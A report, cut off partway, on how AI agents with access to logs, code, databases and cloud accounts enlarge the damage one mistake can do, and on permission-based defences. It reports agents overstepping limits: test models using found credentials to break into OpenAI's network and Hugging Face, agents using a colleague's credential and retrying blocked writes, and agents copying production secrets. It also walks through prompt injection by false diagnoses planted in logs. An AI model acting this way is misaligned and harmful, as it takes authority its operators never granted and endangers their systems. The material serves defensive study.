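# AI agents that act across logs, configuration, databases and infrastructure: how damage spreads and how permissions limit it

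## What these agents do and what they are allowed to touch

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, a tool carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which chooses again. Each action, or tool call, may be a shell command (a typed instruction to a computer's operating system), a database query or a request to a cloud provider. Software engineers were the first to use such agents at scale, mostly to write code. The large cloud providers now also sell agents that diagnose failures in running systems and help repair them. The agent from AWS, Amazon's cloud division, investigates when an alert or support ticket arrives, compares measurements from the running system with its code and recent releases, and draws up a repair plan that another agent can carry out. Microsoft's agent restarts services, adds computing capacity and tightens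 security settings itself, with or without a person approving each action.

This kind of repair work crosses three technical domains, each with its own controls. Backend code is the software that runs on a company's servers, and the repository that stores it. Infrastructure is the machines, networks and cloud services that the code runs on, and the logs they produce. Databases hold the records that customers and staff depend on.

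### One repair job, step by step

Suppose an online shop releases a new version of its checkout service, and customers start to see errors when they look up their orders. An alert starts the agent. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) describes an agent's usual cycle as a thought, an action and an observation, which feeds the next thought. In this case, the first action is to fetch the last hour of logs, and the observation is several hundred errors for order numbers that could not be found. The agent opens the service's configuration file and finds that the database setting points to a test copy of the database. To confirm the diagnosis, it looks up a few of the missing order numbers in the real orders table and finds them all. It corrects the setting and rebuilds the service, replacing the running copies with new ones that use the right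 database.

| Step | Domain | Credential | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the logs | Infrastructure | Cloud login | Reads |
| Open the configuration file | Backend code | Repository key | Reads |
| Look up the order numbers | Databases | Database password | Reads |
| Correct the setting | Backend code | Repository key | Changes |
| Rebuild the service | Infrastructure | Cloud login | Changes |

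Only the last two steps change anything, and each uses a credential the agent already needed for reading. The permissions on the cloud login and the repository key determine whether the agent could have made those changes at the start of the job.

Real products do much the same job. In Microsoft's example for its agent, an engineer asks why an application has connectivity failures. The agent runs diagnostics and finds an invalid connection string, the text that tells a program where its storage is and how to log in. It drafts a plan to correct the setting and restart the application, then carries out the plan after an administrator approves it.

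An assistant that works in a single domain needs much less access. A tool that only suggests code puts text into an editor for a programmer to keep or delete, and it needs no login to the database or the cloud. An assistant that only writes read-only queries needs a database credential, but only one that permits reading. A bad query can return a wrong answer, slow the database down or show private records to the wrong person, but it can't change the records. Both assistants could have helped with the checkout fault, but a person would have carried the finding from one to the other and applied the fix under their own login, with a chance to notice a mistake at each handover. Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job*, a guide for heads of security, treats read-only access as a different concern from access that can also write.

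Most of the tools that developers install for their agents can now modify something, rather than only read or analyse it. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) classified 177,436 public tools built on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. The share of downloads that went to tools that can modify something rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Only 36% of the published tools are of this kind, so developers favour them. Downloads are a rough measure of use, because Stein counts one installation of a package as one use of every tool in it. Much of the growth also came from tools that operate a web browser or a whole computer, so it is weak evidence about agents' access to databases or cloud accounts.

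Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers 998,481 actual tool calls by the company's customers, nearly half of them in software engineering. It found that 0.8% of them, or about 8,000 calls, appear irreversible. This is compatible with the earlier figure, since editing a file is a change but is usually easy to undo. Anthropic's own model classified each call in isolation, so the count would miss a series of calls that were harmless individually but damaging together.

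### Whose permissions the agent uses

A credential is a password, key or token that proves an identity to a system. When a request arrives, the system determines which identity the credential belongs to, looks up what that identity may do, and allows or refuses the request. It does not check the reason for the request. If a password permits deleting rows from a database, the database will delete them whether the request comes from a careful engineer, a careless one or an agent that has misread a log.

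Microsoft's *Agent Permissions* describes how this works for an agent with its own identity. Creating the agent also creates an account for it in the customer's cloud, and the customer chooses which groups of resources that account covers. If the customer assigns no groups, the account can do nothing. At the "Reader" level it can view resources and query logs, and at the "Privileged" level it can also modify resources. If a Reader-level agent needs to restart a service, it asks an administrator to lend it their permissions, and the command runs again under the administrator's credentials. Permissions determine whether the agent can reach a resource, and a separate setting determines whether it must ask for approval before acting.

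A coding agent launched on an engineer's laptop usually starts with all the permissions the engineer has there, because an operating system gives a program the permissions of the account that started it. HelixML's *Your agent shouldn't be you* (2026), a post by a company that sells an alternative, lists what such an agent picks up: the engineer's repository credentials, the keys for logging in to other machines, the open session with the cloud provider and the token for publishing software packages. The engineer has nothing to set up, and HelixML calls this the path of least resistance. It concedes that the approach works well enough for one agent on one machine with its user watching.

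People often hold more permissions than they use. An engineer may have administrator rights over the live database only for a rare emergency, but an agent that starts with the engineer's credentials has those rights every time it runs. Confirmation prompts only partly limit this access. Anthropic warns users of Claude Code, its coding agent, that its file tools require confirmation to work outside the folder where the agent started, but that a shell command, once the user approves it, can write anywhere the user's account can.

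Some products let the customer choose which permissions an agent gets. UiPath's *Governance and trust* describes two ways to log a coding agent in to the company's automation software. A browser login gives the agent the user's account with all its roles, while a separate application login gives it only the permissions granted to that application.

An agent's effective authority is everything it can actually do, including through credentials it finds in files and services that will act on its behalf. This authority determines the blast radius, which is how far the effects of a single mistake can reach. Jarmak (2026) points out in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that a warning in the agent's instructions does not reduce that authority.

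Permissions matter most at the line between staging and production. Production is the live system that customers depend on. Staging is a copy for testing, where a failed experiment does little harm. Amazon's agent also tests changes away from production. When it reviews new code, it builds and runs the change in a separate verification environment before the change reaches production. Staging is useful because it resembles production, but the resemblance also makes the two easy to confuse. They run the same software, and their databases may have the same tables under almost the same names. In the checkout example, one wrong line connected the live shop to test data. If one credential opens both staging and production, the only safeguard against changing the wrong one is the name in the command. Giving the agent a separate credential for each adds another safeguard, because a command aimed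 at the wrong copy then fails.

### Least privilege and the confused deputy

Least privilege is one of eight design principles that Saltzer and Schroeder set out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). It means that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that this limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to examine when someone misuses a privilege. Their example is the military "need-to-know" rule, under which officers with a security clearance may still read only the secret documents their duties require.

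The same paper describes an airline whose booking clerks can make and cancel reservations for passengers whose names they can supply. Boarding staff can also print the full passenger list for their own flights. The airline may want to withhold that list from booking clerks so that police have to ask a manager for it. For the checkout repair, least privilege would mean permission to read one service's logs, look up rows in one table, edit one file and rebuild one service.

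Narrow permissions do not solve every problem. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare offered its customers a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. The engineers wanted the compiler to record which language features people used, so they gave it permission to write files in its own directory, which also contained the company's billing file. Customers could tell the compiler where to put its debugging output, and one of them typed the name of the billing file. The customer had no right to overwrite that file, but the operating system checked the compiler's permission instead, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

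According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the customer and Tymshare, and could not specify which one it was using for a given file. A program becomes a confused deputy when someone gets it to use its legitimate authority to do something they have no authority to do themselves. Least privilege would have helped only partly. If Tymshare's permission had covered only the statistics file, the billing records would have been safe, but a customer could still have ruined the statistics file by typing its name. Hardy proposed replacing file names with capabilities, which are unforgeable tickets that both identify a file and authorize its use. The compiler would hold a ticket for the statistics file, and customers could pass it tickets only for files they had a right to write.

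Hardy also observes that the code for the debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it, but became wrong when someone later gave the compiler an extra permission for an unrelated purpose. The same can happen to an agent that has behaved well for months with access to a repository and then receives the database password.

An agent is more exposed than the compiler was because its instructions can come from anything it reads. An outsider can use the agent's authority through prompt injection, which is text in a log or support ticket that the agent treats as an instruction. A user can also use that authority just by asking. In Microsoft's example, the agent's account can change the setting no matter who asks, so the product sends the plan to an administrator when the engineer who made the request can't approve it.

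### Why ordinary software is easier to confine

Least privilege assumes that somebody can say in advance what a program's job is, which is reasonable for most software. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) compares agents to Android apps. An Android app generally has a single purpose. Its developer picks the permissions it needs from a fixed list and presents them to the user at installation, and an analyst can read the code to check whether the app needs them.

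Reading code in advance can't show which permissions an agent needs, because the agent works out its steps as it goes. The permissions have to be based on a request in ordinary language, and the next request may need different ones. Christodorescu and colleagues use the example of an agent asked to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers store code and track faults. The agent needs access to that issue and permission to write in its comment box, but nothing else in GitLab or the user's browser session. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent no longer needs write access.

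Restricting an agent's list of tools offers limited protection, because the tool that agents use most can do almost anything. *TraceLab* (2026), a study of coding agents, found that both Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex executed commands more often than they read or edited files. A shell command can print a log or, with the right credential, delete a database. An administrator who lets an agent run commands therefore knows very little about what it will do. Stein similarly notes that the risks of a tool that only transfers cryptocurrency are clear, whereas a general-purpose tool such as a browser can download either a necessary file or malware.

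One partial solution is to have the agent write its whole plan first, then give each step only the tool it needs. Del Rosario and colleagues recommend this, using the example of an agent that can use a calculator while it adds up a cost and can send email only at the next step. This suits work whose steps are known beforehand, but a repair is harder to plan. When the checkout alert arrived, nobody could have named the file to edit or the table to query, because finding them took up the first half of the job.

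## How access to several systems enlarges the damage one mistake can do

According to Jarmak, the blast radius ends where somebody has to make a new authorization decision. Its extent depends on access, so an engineer can work it out from a map of the company's credentials without predicting what the agent will do.

The procedure starts with the credentials the agent holds. It adds every resource they open, then any further credentials the agent could read in those resources. It repeats these steps with the longer list until a round finds no new credentials. The procedure always ends because a company has a finite number of credentials and every round except the last adds at least one.

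### A worked example

A hypothetical company that rents out holiday cottages has a code repository, a cloud account, a production database of bookings and a store of backups. The company asks an agent to fix a failing test and gives it only a key to the repository.

| Round | Credential | What it opens | New credential readable there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Repository key | The company's code | Cloud token, in a release script |
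| 2 | Cloud token | Servers, logs and service settings | Database password, in the booking service's settings |
| 3 | Database password | Bookings and customer records | Backup key, in a table used by the nightly backup job |
| 4 | Backup key | All the backups | None |

The agent can reach all four systems starting from one repository key, although nobody meant to give it access to the database or the backups. Each of the other credentials is stored where it is because some program needs it there to run unattended.

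What a credential permits matters as much as where it is stored. If the cloud token could only restart the booking service, the agent couldn't read the service's settings, and the search would end in the second round. If the backup key could only add new backups, the agent could reach the backup store but not destroy anything in it. If one credential can delete both the live database and its backups, as at the software company PocketOS in 2026, the backups protect against disk failure but not against an agent that holds that credential.

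The map also has to include indirect routes. Jarmak points out that an agent with no permission to delete a backup may still be able to delete it by taking on an administrator's role, editing the policy that sets its own permissions, or calling an unrestricted service.

A setting that blocks one route may therefore leave an agent able to do just as much damage. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) lists 599 consequential outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project, and reports which of them three coding agents could bring about under different settings. OpenCode's planning mode blocks the file editor but not the shell, and the agent could bring about the same 537 outcomes as in its normal building mode. The planning mode of Google's Gemini CLI removes the shell, and the number of outcomes fell from 552 to 76.

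Readable credentials are common. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites a survey that found 28.65 million newly leaked secrets in public code repositories on GitHub in 2025. Configuration files for MCP tools held 24,008 secrets, of which 2,117 were valid. Only the valid secrets could give an agent access to another system. The survey covered only public repositories, though, and developers probably take less care in the private ones where a company's agents work.

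Agents can also widen access while they work. *SNARE* (2026) describes a test in which the prompt asked only for an old database to be moved to a new layout. All four combinations of agent and model opened a file of production credentials and copied them into other files, though the job didn't require it. Anyone who can read those files can now use the credentials too, so a map of access drawn before the job is out of date.

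### What changes when one agent holds all the keys

Giving one agent access to several systems has three effects. Its permissions add up, information it reads in one system can give it access to another, and controls that relied on different people holding different credentials no longer work.

Suppose backend code, infrastructure and databases each offer ten read operations and ten write operations. An agent confined to one domain can misuse 20 operations, and an agent with access to all three can misuse 60. The company hasn't created any new permissions, but a single session that goes wrong can now use all 60 operations.

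Some permissions are also more dangerous in combination. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) discusses an agent that can read private data, receive text from outsiders and send messages out. Such an agent can leak the data even though each call would pass if checked separately.

Credentials unlocked access at the cottage company, but ordinary information can do the same. The checkout repair succeeded because errors in the logs led the agent to the configuration file. An agent that misreads a log can also carry its mistake into another system. If it wrongly concludes that the live database is a broken test copy, an agent with access only to the logs writes a mistaken report, while one that can also change databases may delete the live one. An instruction that somebody has planted in a log can also lead an agent to act on other systems.

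Withdrawing an agent's permission to read before granting it permission to write doesn't stop it from writing out what it has already read. Parkinson and colleagues point out that this data stays in the agent's context, the text the model works from. Under their proposed design, the system that issues credentials would record which kinds of data a session had accessed and refuse forbidden combinations until the session ended and the agent's context was gone.

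In the most serious case so far, in July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking ability broke into OpenAI's own network and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models used credentials they found in one system to get into others, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

The loss of controls between people is harder to see on a list of permissions. Companies have long divided sensitive work so that nobody can complete it alone, a practice that *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) traces to accounting. At the cottage company, a developer might write a change that removes a table from the database, but a database administrator, who holds the password, would have to run it and could ask questions or refuse. If the company gives one agent both the repository key and the database password, it loses that check without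 anyone having decided to remove it.

Chen and colleagues' results for OpenAI's Codex isolate this effect. In the modes that require approval, Codex could bring about 597 of the 599 outcomes, but 279 of them needed a second party, either the user or a reviewing model. In Full Access mode, it could bring about all 599 alone. Changing the mode added only two outcomes but raised the share Codex could bring about alone from 53% to 100%. The study gives every outcome equal weight and measures what is possible rather than what is likely, so it doesn't show how much more damage Full Access causes in practice.

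### Counting the paths between domains

The routes that the unlocking effect opens can be counted as paths, where a path is one read operation followed by one write operation that depends on what the agent read. Suppose there are *d* domains, each with *r* read operations and *w* write operations. An agent confined to one domain has *r* × *w* paths, so *d* separate agents have *d* × *r* × *w* in total. One agent with access to all *d* domains can follow any of its *d* × *r* reads with any of its *d* × *w* writes, which gives it *d*² × *r* × *w* paths.

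With three domains and ten operations of each kind, the separate agents have 300 paths and the combined agent has 900. The 600 extra paths all cross from one domain to another. In general, *d* domains have *d*(*d* − 1) × *r* × *w* crossing paths, so each added domain adds more paths than the one before. A fourth domain would add 100 paths within itself and 600 between it and the other three, bringing the total to 1,600.

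| Arrangement | All paths | Paths that cross domains |
|---|---|---|
| Three agents, one domain each | 300 | 0 |
| One agent that reads everywhere and writes in one domain | 300 | 200 |
| One agent that reads everywhere and writes in two domains | 600 | 400 |
| One agent that reads and writes everywhere | 900 | 600 |

The checkout repair fits the third row because the agent read from all three domains but changed only the code repository and the infrastructure. Withholding permission to change the database would have removed 300 paths without hindering the repair. Confining the agent to one domain would have removed the dangerous paths between domains, but also the ones it needed to find the fault.

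These figures count paths, so one that ends with restarting a service counts the same as one that ends with deleting a database. Estimating expected loss would require multiplying the chance of each harmful outcome by the loss it would cause, then adding up the results. The chances aren't known. Jarmak's review of how to contain agents found incident reports and accounts from single organisations, but no controlled comparisons.

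The count also leaves out some of the danger, because it excludes longer chains, such as the four rounds at the cottage company, and treats the paths inside a domain as the baseline even though one domain can be large. Parkinson and colleagues give the example of an agent that connects to GitHub with an older type of access token. The agent needs two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one repository, but the token gives it about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository its user can access.

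### Engineers already hold this access

A senior engineer at a small company may well have access to the code, the cloud account, the database and the backups. The reachability procedure would give the same result for that engineer as for an agent with the same access. Companies have accepted this risk from engineers for decades, so it is reasonable to ask why an agent would be more dangerous.

Permissions that people hold but don't use are part of the reason one mistake can do so much damage. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis of cloud accounts, in which identities used only 1% of their permissions. An agent looking for a way to finish its task may try the unused ones.

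Speed and persistence make that more likely. The models in the Hugging Face incident took about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13, most of which failed (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). A person would tire long before that, but a failed attempt takes an agent little time or effort, so one success among thousands of failures can be enough. Those models were trying to solve hacking problems, however, and an agent repairing a checkout service has less reason to try every possible way in.

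Lim and Neo (2026) tested agents on ordinary coding work in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*. They cut off 100 real coding sessions partway and had a second model play the user and the tools from that point. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to submit its changes for review. The service rejects the agent's credential, but a nearby file contains a named colleague's valid credential. An engineer might be expected to pause and ask.

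Each of the three models Lim and Neo tested used the colleague's credential in one to six of its 100 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro most often. In one run, DeepSeek reasoned that switching accounts "might be risky" and then switched anyway. When the simulated user objected, it used the colleague's account again to withdraw the submission. In a different scenario, with a write-protected file, the models often tried another workaround when the first one failed. In one run, a model tried six.

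The agents usually left the colleague's key alone. Agents that saw the key may have used it more often than the overall rate suggests, because in some sessions the agent never ran a command that would have revealed it. Lim and Neo didn't test any engineers, so their experiment can't show that people are more careful. But a low rate matters more for an agent that runs constantly. If agents use the wrong key one time in 100 and the occasions are independent, the chance of at least one such mistake in 100 occasions is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

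Parkinson and colleagues observe that earlier schemes for rationing access relied partly on employees' wish to avoid an audit, which doesn't restrain an agent. Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) point out in *SoK*, a survey of research on agent security, that ordinary access control checks an identity at login and then assumes its holder will keep behaving as expected, but an agent's behaviour can change with the last thing it read. An agent with permission to read email might summarise meeting notes or extract password-reset links, depending on what the emails contain.

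If one engineer already has access to every system, giving an agent the same access doesn't remove a check between colleagues, because there was none. The engineer's own access could also do with narrowing. In a larger company, an agent may have a combination of access that no single engineer has, so granting it can remove such a check.

### Whether several separate agents would be safer

A company could instead use three agents, each with access to one domain. A mistake would then stay within one domain as long as the agents couldn't influence one another. But in a repair that crosses domains, the agent that reads the logs has to tell another agent what it found, and so influences what that agent does.

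*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) describes when agents' separate permissions recombine. In its model, an arrow runs from one agent to another if the first can write to something the second reads. Arrows run both ways between agents that can message each other, because even a reply can carry an instruction. A company can set a threshold so that minor links don't count. An agent's "effective autonomy" is its own permissions plus those of every agent it can reach by following the arrows.

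The three agents with 300 paths quickly lose their separation when one can write something another reads. If the infrastructure agent can write tickets that the database agent reads, anything it finds in a log can lead to a change in the database, which adds 100 paths. If the code agent can also write to a file that the infrastructure agent reads, its findings can lead to changes in infrastructure and, through the tickets, in the database. This adds another 200 paths, for a total of 600. If two-way message channels replace these one-way links, every agent can influence every other, and the total returns to 900.

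The possible links are also laborious to review because there are so many. Parisel calculates that a full check of *n* agents with up to *m* actions each may have to examine *n*(*n* − 1) × *m*² pairs, in which one agent writes and another reads. This formula has the same form as the one for cross-domain paths, and the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of agents.

Parisel picks out the links that matter most by arranging a company's resources in a tree, like an organisation chart, and measuring how far apart two of them are. If their branches meet *D* levels below the top, the distance is 2^−(2*D* + 1), multiplied by a sensitivity factor between 1 and 2. With a factor of 1.75, two resources are 0.875 apart if their branches meet only at the top, and about 0.219 apart if they meet one level down. A link that lets an agent influence work far from its own is therefore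 more likely to pass the threshold.

Parisel acknowledges that the method doesn't represent time or the order of events, and that it sets the distance between reading a database and deleting it to zero because both concern the same resource. The method is also deliberately pessimistic. An arrow means that one agent could influence another, but the second agent might refuse, so 900 is an upper bound for linked agents. When a single agent has all the permissions, there is no second agent that could refuse.

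Whether the second agent refuses depends on how it treats requests. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which an agent that lacks a permission sends a request to one that has it, and the second agent accepts the request as a legitimate instruction. This is Hardy's confused deputy again, with an agent in place of the compiler. Approval can fail in a similar way. In one of Parisel's examples, an agent requesting access writes the evidence that a second agent reads before deciding whether to grant it. Each agent stays within its own limits, but the first can influence the decision on its own request.

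Adding agents may not divide the permissions among them. Chen and colleagues found that the helper agents Codex starts inherit the main agent's permissions. In OpenCode, a helper meant only for exploring code could cause all 537 of the outcomes that the main agent could. When permissions are shared this way, any one of the agents could act without the others.

One remedy is to let permissions only shrink as work passes from agent to agent. *Bounded Agents* (2026) proves that under this rule each agent's blast radius lies within that of the agent above it, so a compromised helper can do no more than its own permissions allow. But the rule also requires whoever is at the top of the chain to hold all the permissions the helpers will need. If that is an agent and not a person, a single agent again has access to all the systems involved.

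Another remedy is to review the agents' combined output. *Deny Without Disabling* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) examines contributions that are acceptable individually but together make a prohibited use possible. In its controlled experiments, reviewing the combined result cut the share of prohibited uses that went through from 86.0% to zero, without blocking any authorized uses.

A company can also restrict what the agents tell each other. In the checkout repair, the infrastructure agent could be allowed to send the database agent only a list of order numbers, and the database agent could be allowed to reply only whether each order exists. A mistake in the logs could still make the database agent look up the wrong orders, but the infrastructure agent could not ask it to delete a table.

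## Reading logs: how data becomes instructions and secrets become keys

The checkout repair began when the agent fetched an hour of logs. Reading a log changes nothing by itself, but it can lead to damage. Text in a log can steer what the agent does next, and a password or token in a log can give the agent access nobody intended.

### From a web request to the agent's context

Suppose a stranger asks the online shop for a page that doesn't exist. The web server returns an error and writes a line to its log. The shop's software supplies part of that line, such as the time and the error code, but the rest comes from the stranger's computer, including the requested address and the browser's name. The stranger can put almost any text in those parts.

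A logging system collects these lines from all the shop's servers and stores them where engineers can search them. When errors become too frequent, it raises an alert, which starts the agent. The agent searches for recent errors, and the matching lines enter its context alongside its instructions. The stranger has now written something the agent reads, without logging in to anything. Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that the model receives the lines and its instructions as one sequence of text and can't reliably judge an instruction by where it came from.

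The agent can't ignore what it finds in logs, since errors about missing orders led it to the faulty configuration file. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that people often want an agent to adjust its task to what it discovers. They distinguish a useful adjustment from prompt injection by who supplied the text and how far it changes the task. An ordinary log line mixes words from the shop's software with words from strangers, so the agent often can't tell who supplied which words.

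Secrets can also reach the agent through logs. When an employee opens the shop's administration page, the browser sends a session token, a temporary credential that keeps the employee logged in. If the page fails and the software logs the whole request for debugging, the log will include the token. An agent that reads it could act as that employee until the token expires. Customers sometimes type a password into the username box, which puts it in the log of failed logins. Software can also leak its own credentials, for example by logging the full connection string when a database connection fails.

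Even without an attacker, an agent with permission only to read logs may turn out to have access to the database, because the logs can contain credentials. A map of what an agent can reach therefore has to include those credentials. The agent can also spread a secret by quoting a log line in a support ticket, and its own session may produce another log that contains the same line. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends that records of agents' work store identifiers, labels and hashes (short fingerprints computed from the content) instead of the content itself. The recommendation is meant to save money on long sessions, but such records also contain fewer secrets.

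### What happened when researchers planted a false diagnosis

In *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (2025), Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues tested whether an outsider could steer a repair agent through its telemetry. Telemetry means logs, measurements such as error counts, and traces, which follow one request through several services. AIOps means using AI in IT operations.

The attacker in these tests had no login and didn't know which model the agent used. Programs usually record failures in detail, so an automated tool sent requests that were likely to fail and put misleading text in the parts of each request that a visitor controls. On one test site, 120 requests produced 29 log entries containing the planted text. The failed requests also triggered the alert that started the agent.

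The planted text contained a plausible but false explanation for the errors, along with a fix that would make the system less secure. It included no instruction to abandon the task, so an agent that accepted the explanation would treat the fix as part of the repair.

Pasquini and colleagues tested two agent designs with two OpenAI models (GPT-4o and GPT-4.1) on three applications: a social network, an online shop and a hotel booking site. They tried to induce three harmful repairs: installing software from an untrusted source, going back to a version with known security holes, and weakening a security setting. They ran each of the 36 combinations five times, and the agent chose the attacker's repair in 90% of the 180 trials.

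The attack worked 97% of the time on the social network but 82% on the hotel site, where an attacker could plant text only in the web addresses that the traces recorded, and URL encoding garbled much of it. It worked less often on GPT-4.1 (84%) than on GPT-4o (96%). Both models are now old, so these figures are a poor guide to how often the attack would work today.

A trial counted as a success if the agent proposed the attacker's repair, so an engineer who had to approve the repair could still have refused. But the agents sometimes added true details that the attacker hadn't supplied, such as the exact version of the web server. These details would make the false diagnosis more convincing to the engineer.

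The researchers also tried replacing the false diagnosis with ten well-known kinds of prompt injection, most of which openly tell a model to drop its instructions or its limits. None worked, and in about half of those runs the agent recognised the attack and proposed countermeasures. But prompt-injection detectors did badly against the false diagnoses, which read much like the material an agent is supposed to find in a log. Microsoft's and Meta's detectors missed all of them, and a third, DataSentinel, caught only 15%.

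### Current models and repeated attempts

Newer models are much harder to mislead. Anthropic's September 2026 report on Claude Fable 5.1 includes a test by Gray Swan, a company that runs public competitions in attacking AI models. The test used 1,804 attacks from those competitions that had worked across several models. An attacker had a 0.1% chance of success against Fable 5.1 with one attempt and a 1.0% chance with 15. With 15 attempts, the chance was 9.2% against Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another company, and between 24% and 53% against most of the others.

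That test used a fixed set of attacks, but a real attacker can adapt. So Gray Swan also trained two automated attackers on 40 coding scenarios and gave each 200 attempts per scenario. Anthropic measured the results with and without "probes", which inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it.

| Attack on Fable 5.1 | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
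| Earlier attacker, no probes | 9.26% | 31 of 40 |
| Earlier attacker, with probes | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Stronger attacker, no probes | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Stronger attacker, with probes | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |

Anthropic considers these conditions far easier than those a real attacker would face, because the attackers had trained on the same scenarios used in the test. A stranger writing to a company's logs doesn't know how its agent is set up.

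All of the stronger attacker's successes without probes also came when an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead of Fable 5.1. This happens when a safety filter flags a request as possibly involving hacking or dangerous biology. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack, but the filter may have diverted the most dangerous ones. Server logs are full of security-related text, so a repair agent could trigger the same filter. A company that chooses a model for its resistance to injection needs to know which model will answer in those cases.

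Anthropic has since replaced Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2, which *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced in November. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in late September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol but gives no figure. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol scored 97.13% against injections in outside content, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, reports successful attacks on models from every leading provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The companies use different attacks, so their scores can't be compared directly.

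A low attack success rate protects less when the attacker can keep trying. Similarly, an agent that uses the wrong key one time in 100 will probably do so at least once in 100 uses. If 97.13% were the chance of resisting each attempt and the attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding within 24 attempts. At Fable 5.1's attack success rate of 0.1%, it would take about 690. For this reason, Willison argues that a product that stops 95% of attacks would get a failing grade in web security.

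Real attempts aren't independent, though. With probes on, the earlier attacker succeeded in 2.05% of its attempts on Fable 5.1. At least one of 200 attempts succeeded in 45% of scenarios, compared with the roughly 98% expected if successes had been spread evenly. The attacker succeeded repeatedly in some scenarios and never in more than half. A company with a low average rate may therefore be quite safe or quite exposed, depending on which kind of scenario its agent resembles.

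An attacker gets one attempt each time the agent investigates and reads the planted text, however many requests they send. But an outsider who can trigger alerts can influence how often the agent runs. In Pasquini and colleagues' tests, just over 100 errors in a minute were enough to trigger an alert. Capping automatic investigations would limit the attacker's attempts but could delay a real repair. A burst of alerts may also draw an engineer's attention. Running the agent on a fixed schedule prevents the attacker from choosing when it runs but leaves the planted text in the log. When Pasquini and colleagues tried this, the attack still worked in 11 of 15 trials.

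### Two rules for dangerous combinations

Since no current model resists every attack, another approach is to limit what a misled agent can do. Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the leak-prone combination that Parkinson and colleagues also describe: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with the outside world. Willison advises people who assemble their own agents from different tools to avoid the combination entirely.

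Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is broader. It allows an agent no more than two of these properties in one session:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change things or communicate externally.

If a job needs all three and the agent can't restart with an empty context, a person has to supervise the agent, or its work has to be checked in some other reliable way.

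A single search gives the checkout agent both private data and untrusted content, because customers' details and strangers' text appear in the same logs. If the agent can also send data out, as an agent with an unrestricted shell usually can, it completes the lethal trifecta. If the company blocks all outgoing traffic, so that the agent can only edit configuration and restart services, the trifecta is no longer complete and stealing data is much harder. But a false diagnosis could still lead the agent to weaken a security setting, which requires no outgoing message.

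Meta's rule covers this case because changing a system counts as one of its three properties. The checkout agent has all three, so it shouldn't run unsupervised unless the company removes one.

| What the company removes | How the agent then works | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | It sees only the parts of a log that outsiders can't write | Clues in what customers typed |
| Sensitive access | It works in staging, with invented data and no production credentials | Faults that appear only in production |
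| Power to change or send | It writes a diagnosis, and an engineer makes the repair | Immediate repair when no engineer is available |

Meta also lets an agent swap one property for another during a session, as long as this breaks the path from untrusted text to a harmful action. For example, an agent could browse the web, permanently lose its ability to communicate, and then gain access to internal systems. This wouldn't help the checkout agent, which has to change something after reading the logs.

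Neither rule prevents ordinary mistakes. An agent that reads only trusted data can still confuse staging with production and delete the wrong database. Meta says its rule supplements least privilege, and warns that supervision can fail when a user approves a warning without reading it.

### Masking secrets before storage

Masking removes secrets from the log before an agent can find them. The program that writes the log replaces the contents of fields such as "password" and "session token" with a fixed marker. It can also search the rest of the text for strings that look like known types of keys. It should do both before storing the line, because logging systems often copy entries to backups and other tools. A filter just in front of the agent would leave the secret readable in those copies.

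A password typed into the username box can get past masking, because it's in the wrong field and may look like any other word. Masking also won't catch a false diagnosis, because it contains no secret.

Masking hinders the agent's diagnosis mainly by hiding which credential a service used. If one of the shop's servers still has an old database password, its masked entries look the same as the other servers'. The company can recover some of this information by replacing the password with a keyed hash, a fingerprint that only someone with a separate key can compute. Different fingerprints would show that one server had a different password without revealing either password. An ordinary hash would be less safe, because anyone could compute the hashes of common passwords and look for a match.

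### Replacing free text with structured fields

Pasquini and colleagues propose a defence, AIOpsShield, that removes outsiders' text from what the agent reads. Before the agent goes into service, a tool sends requests to the application with a harmless marker word in every part that a visitor controls. It then searches the telemetry for the marker to find where outsiders' text can end up. With help from a language model, it builds a template for each type of entry it finds. The three test applications needed 84, 12 and 132 templates.

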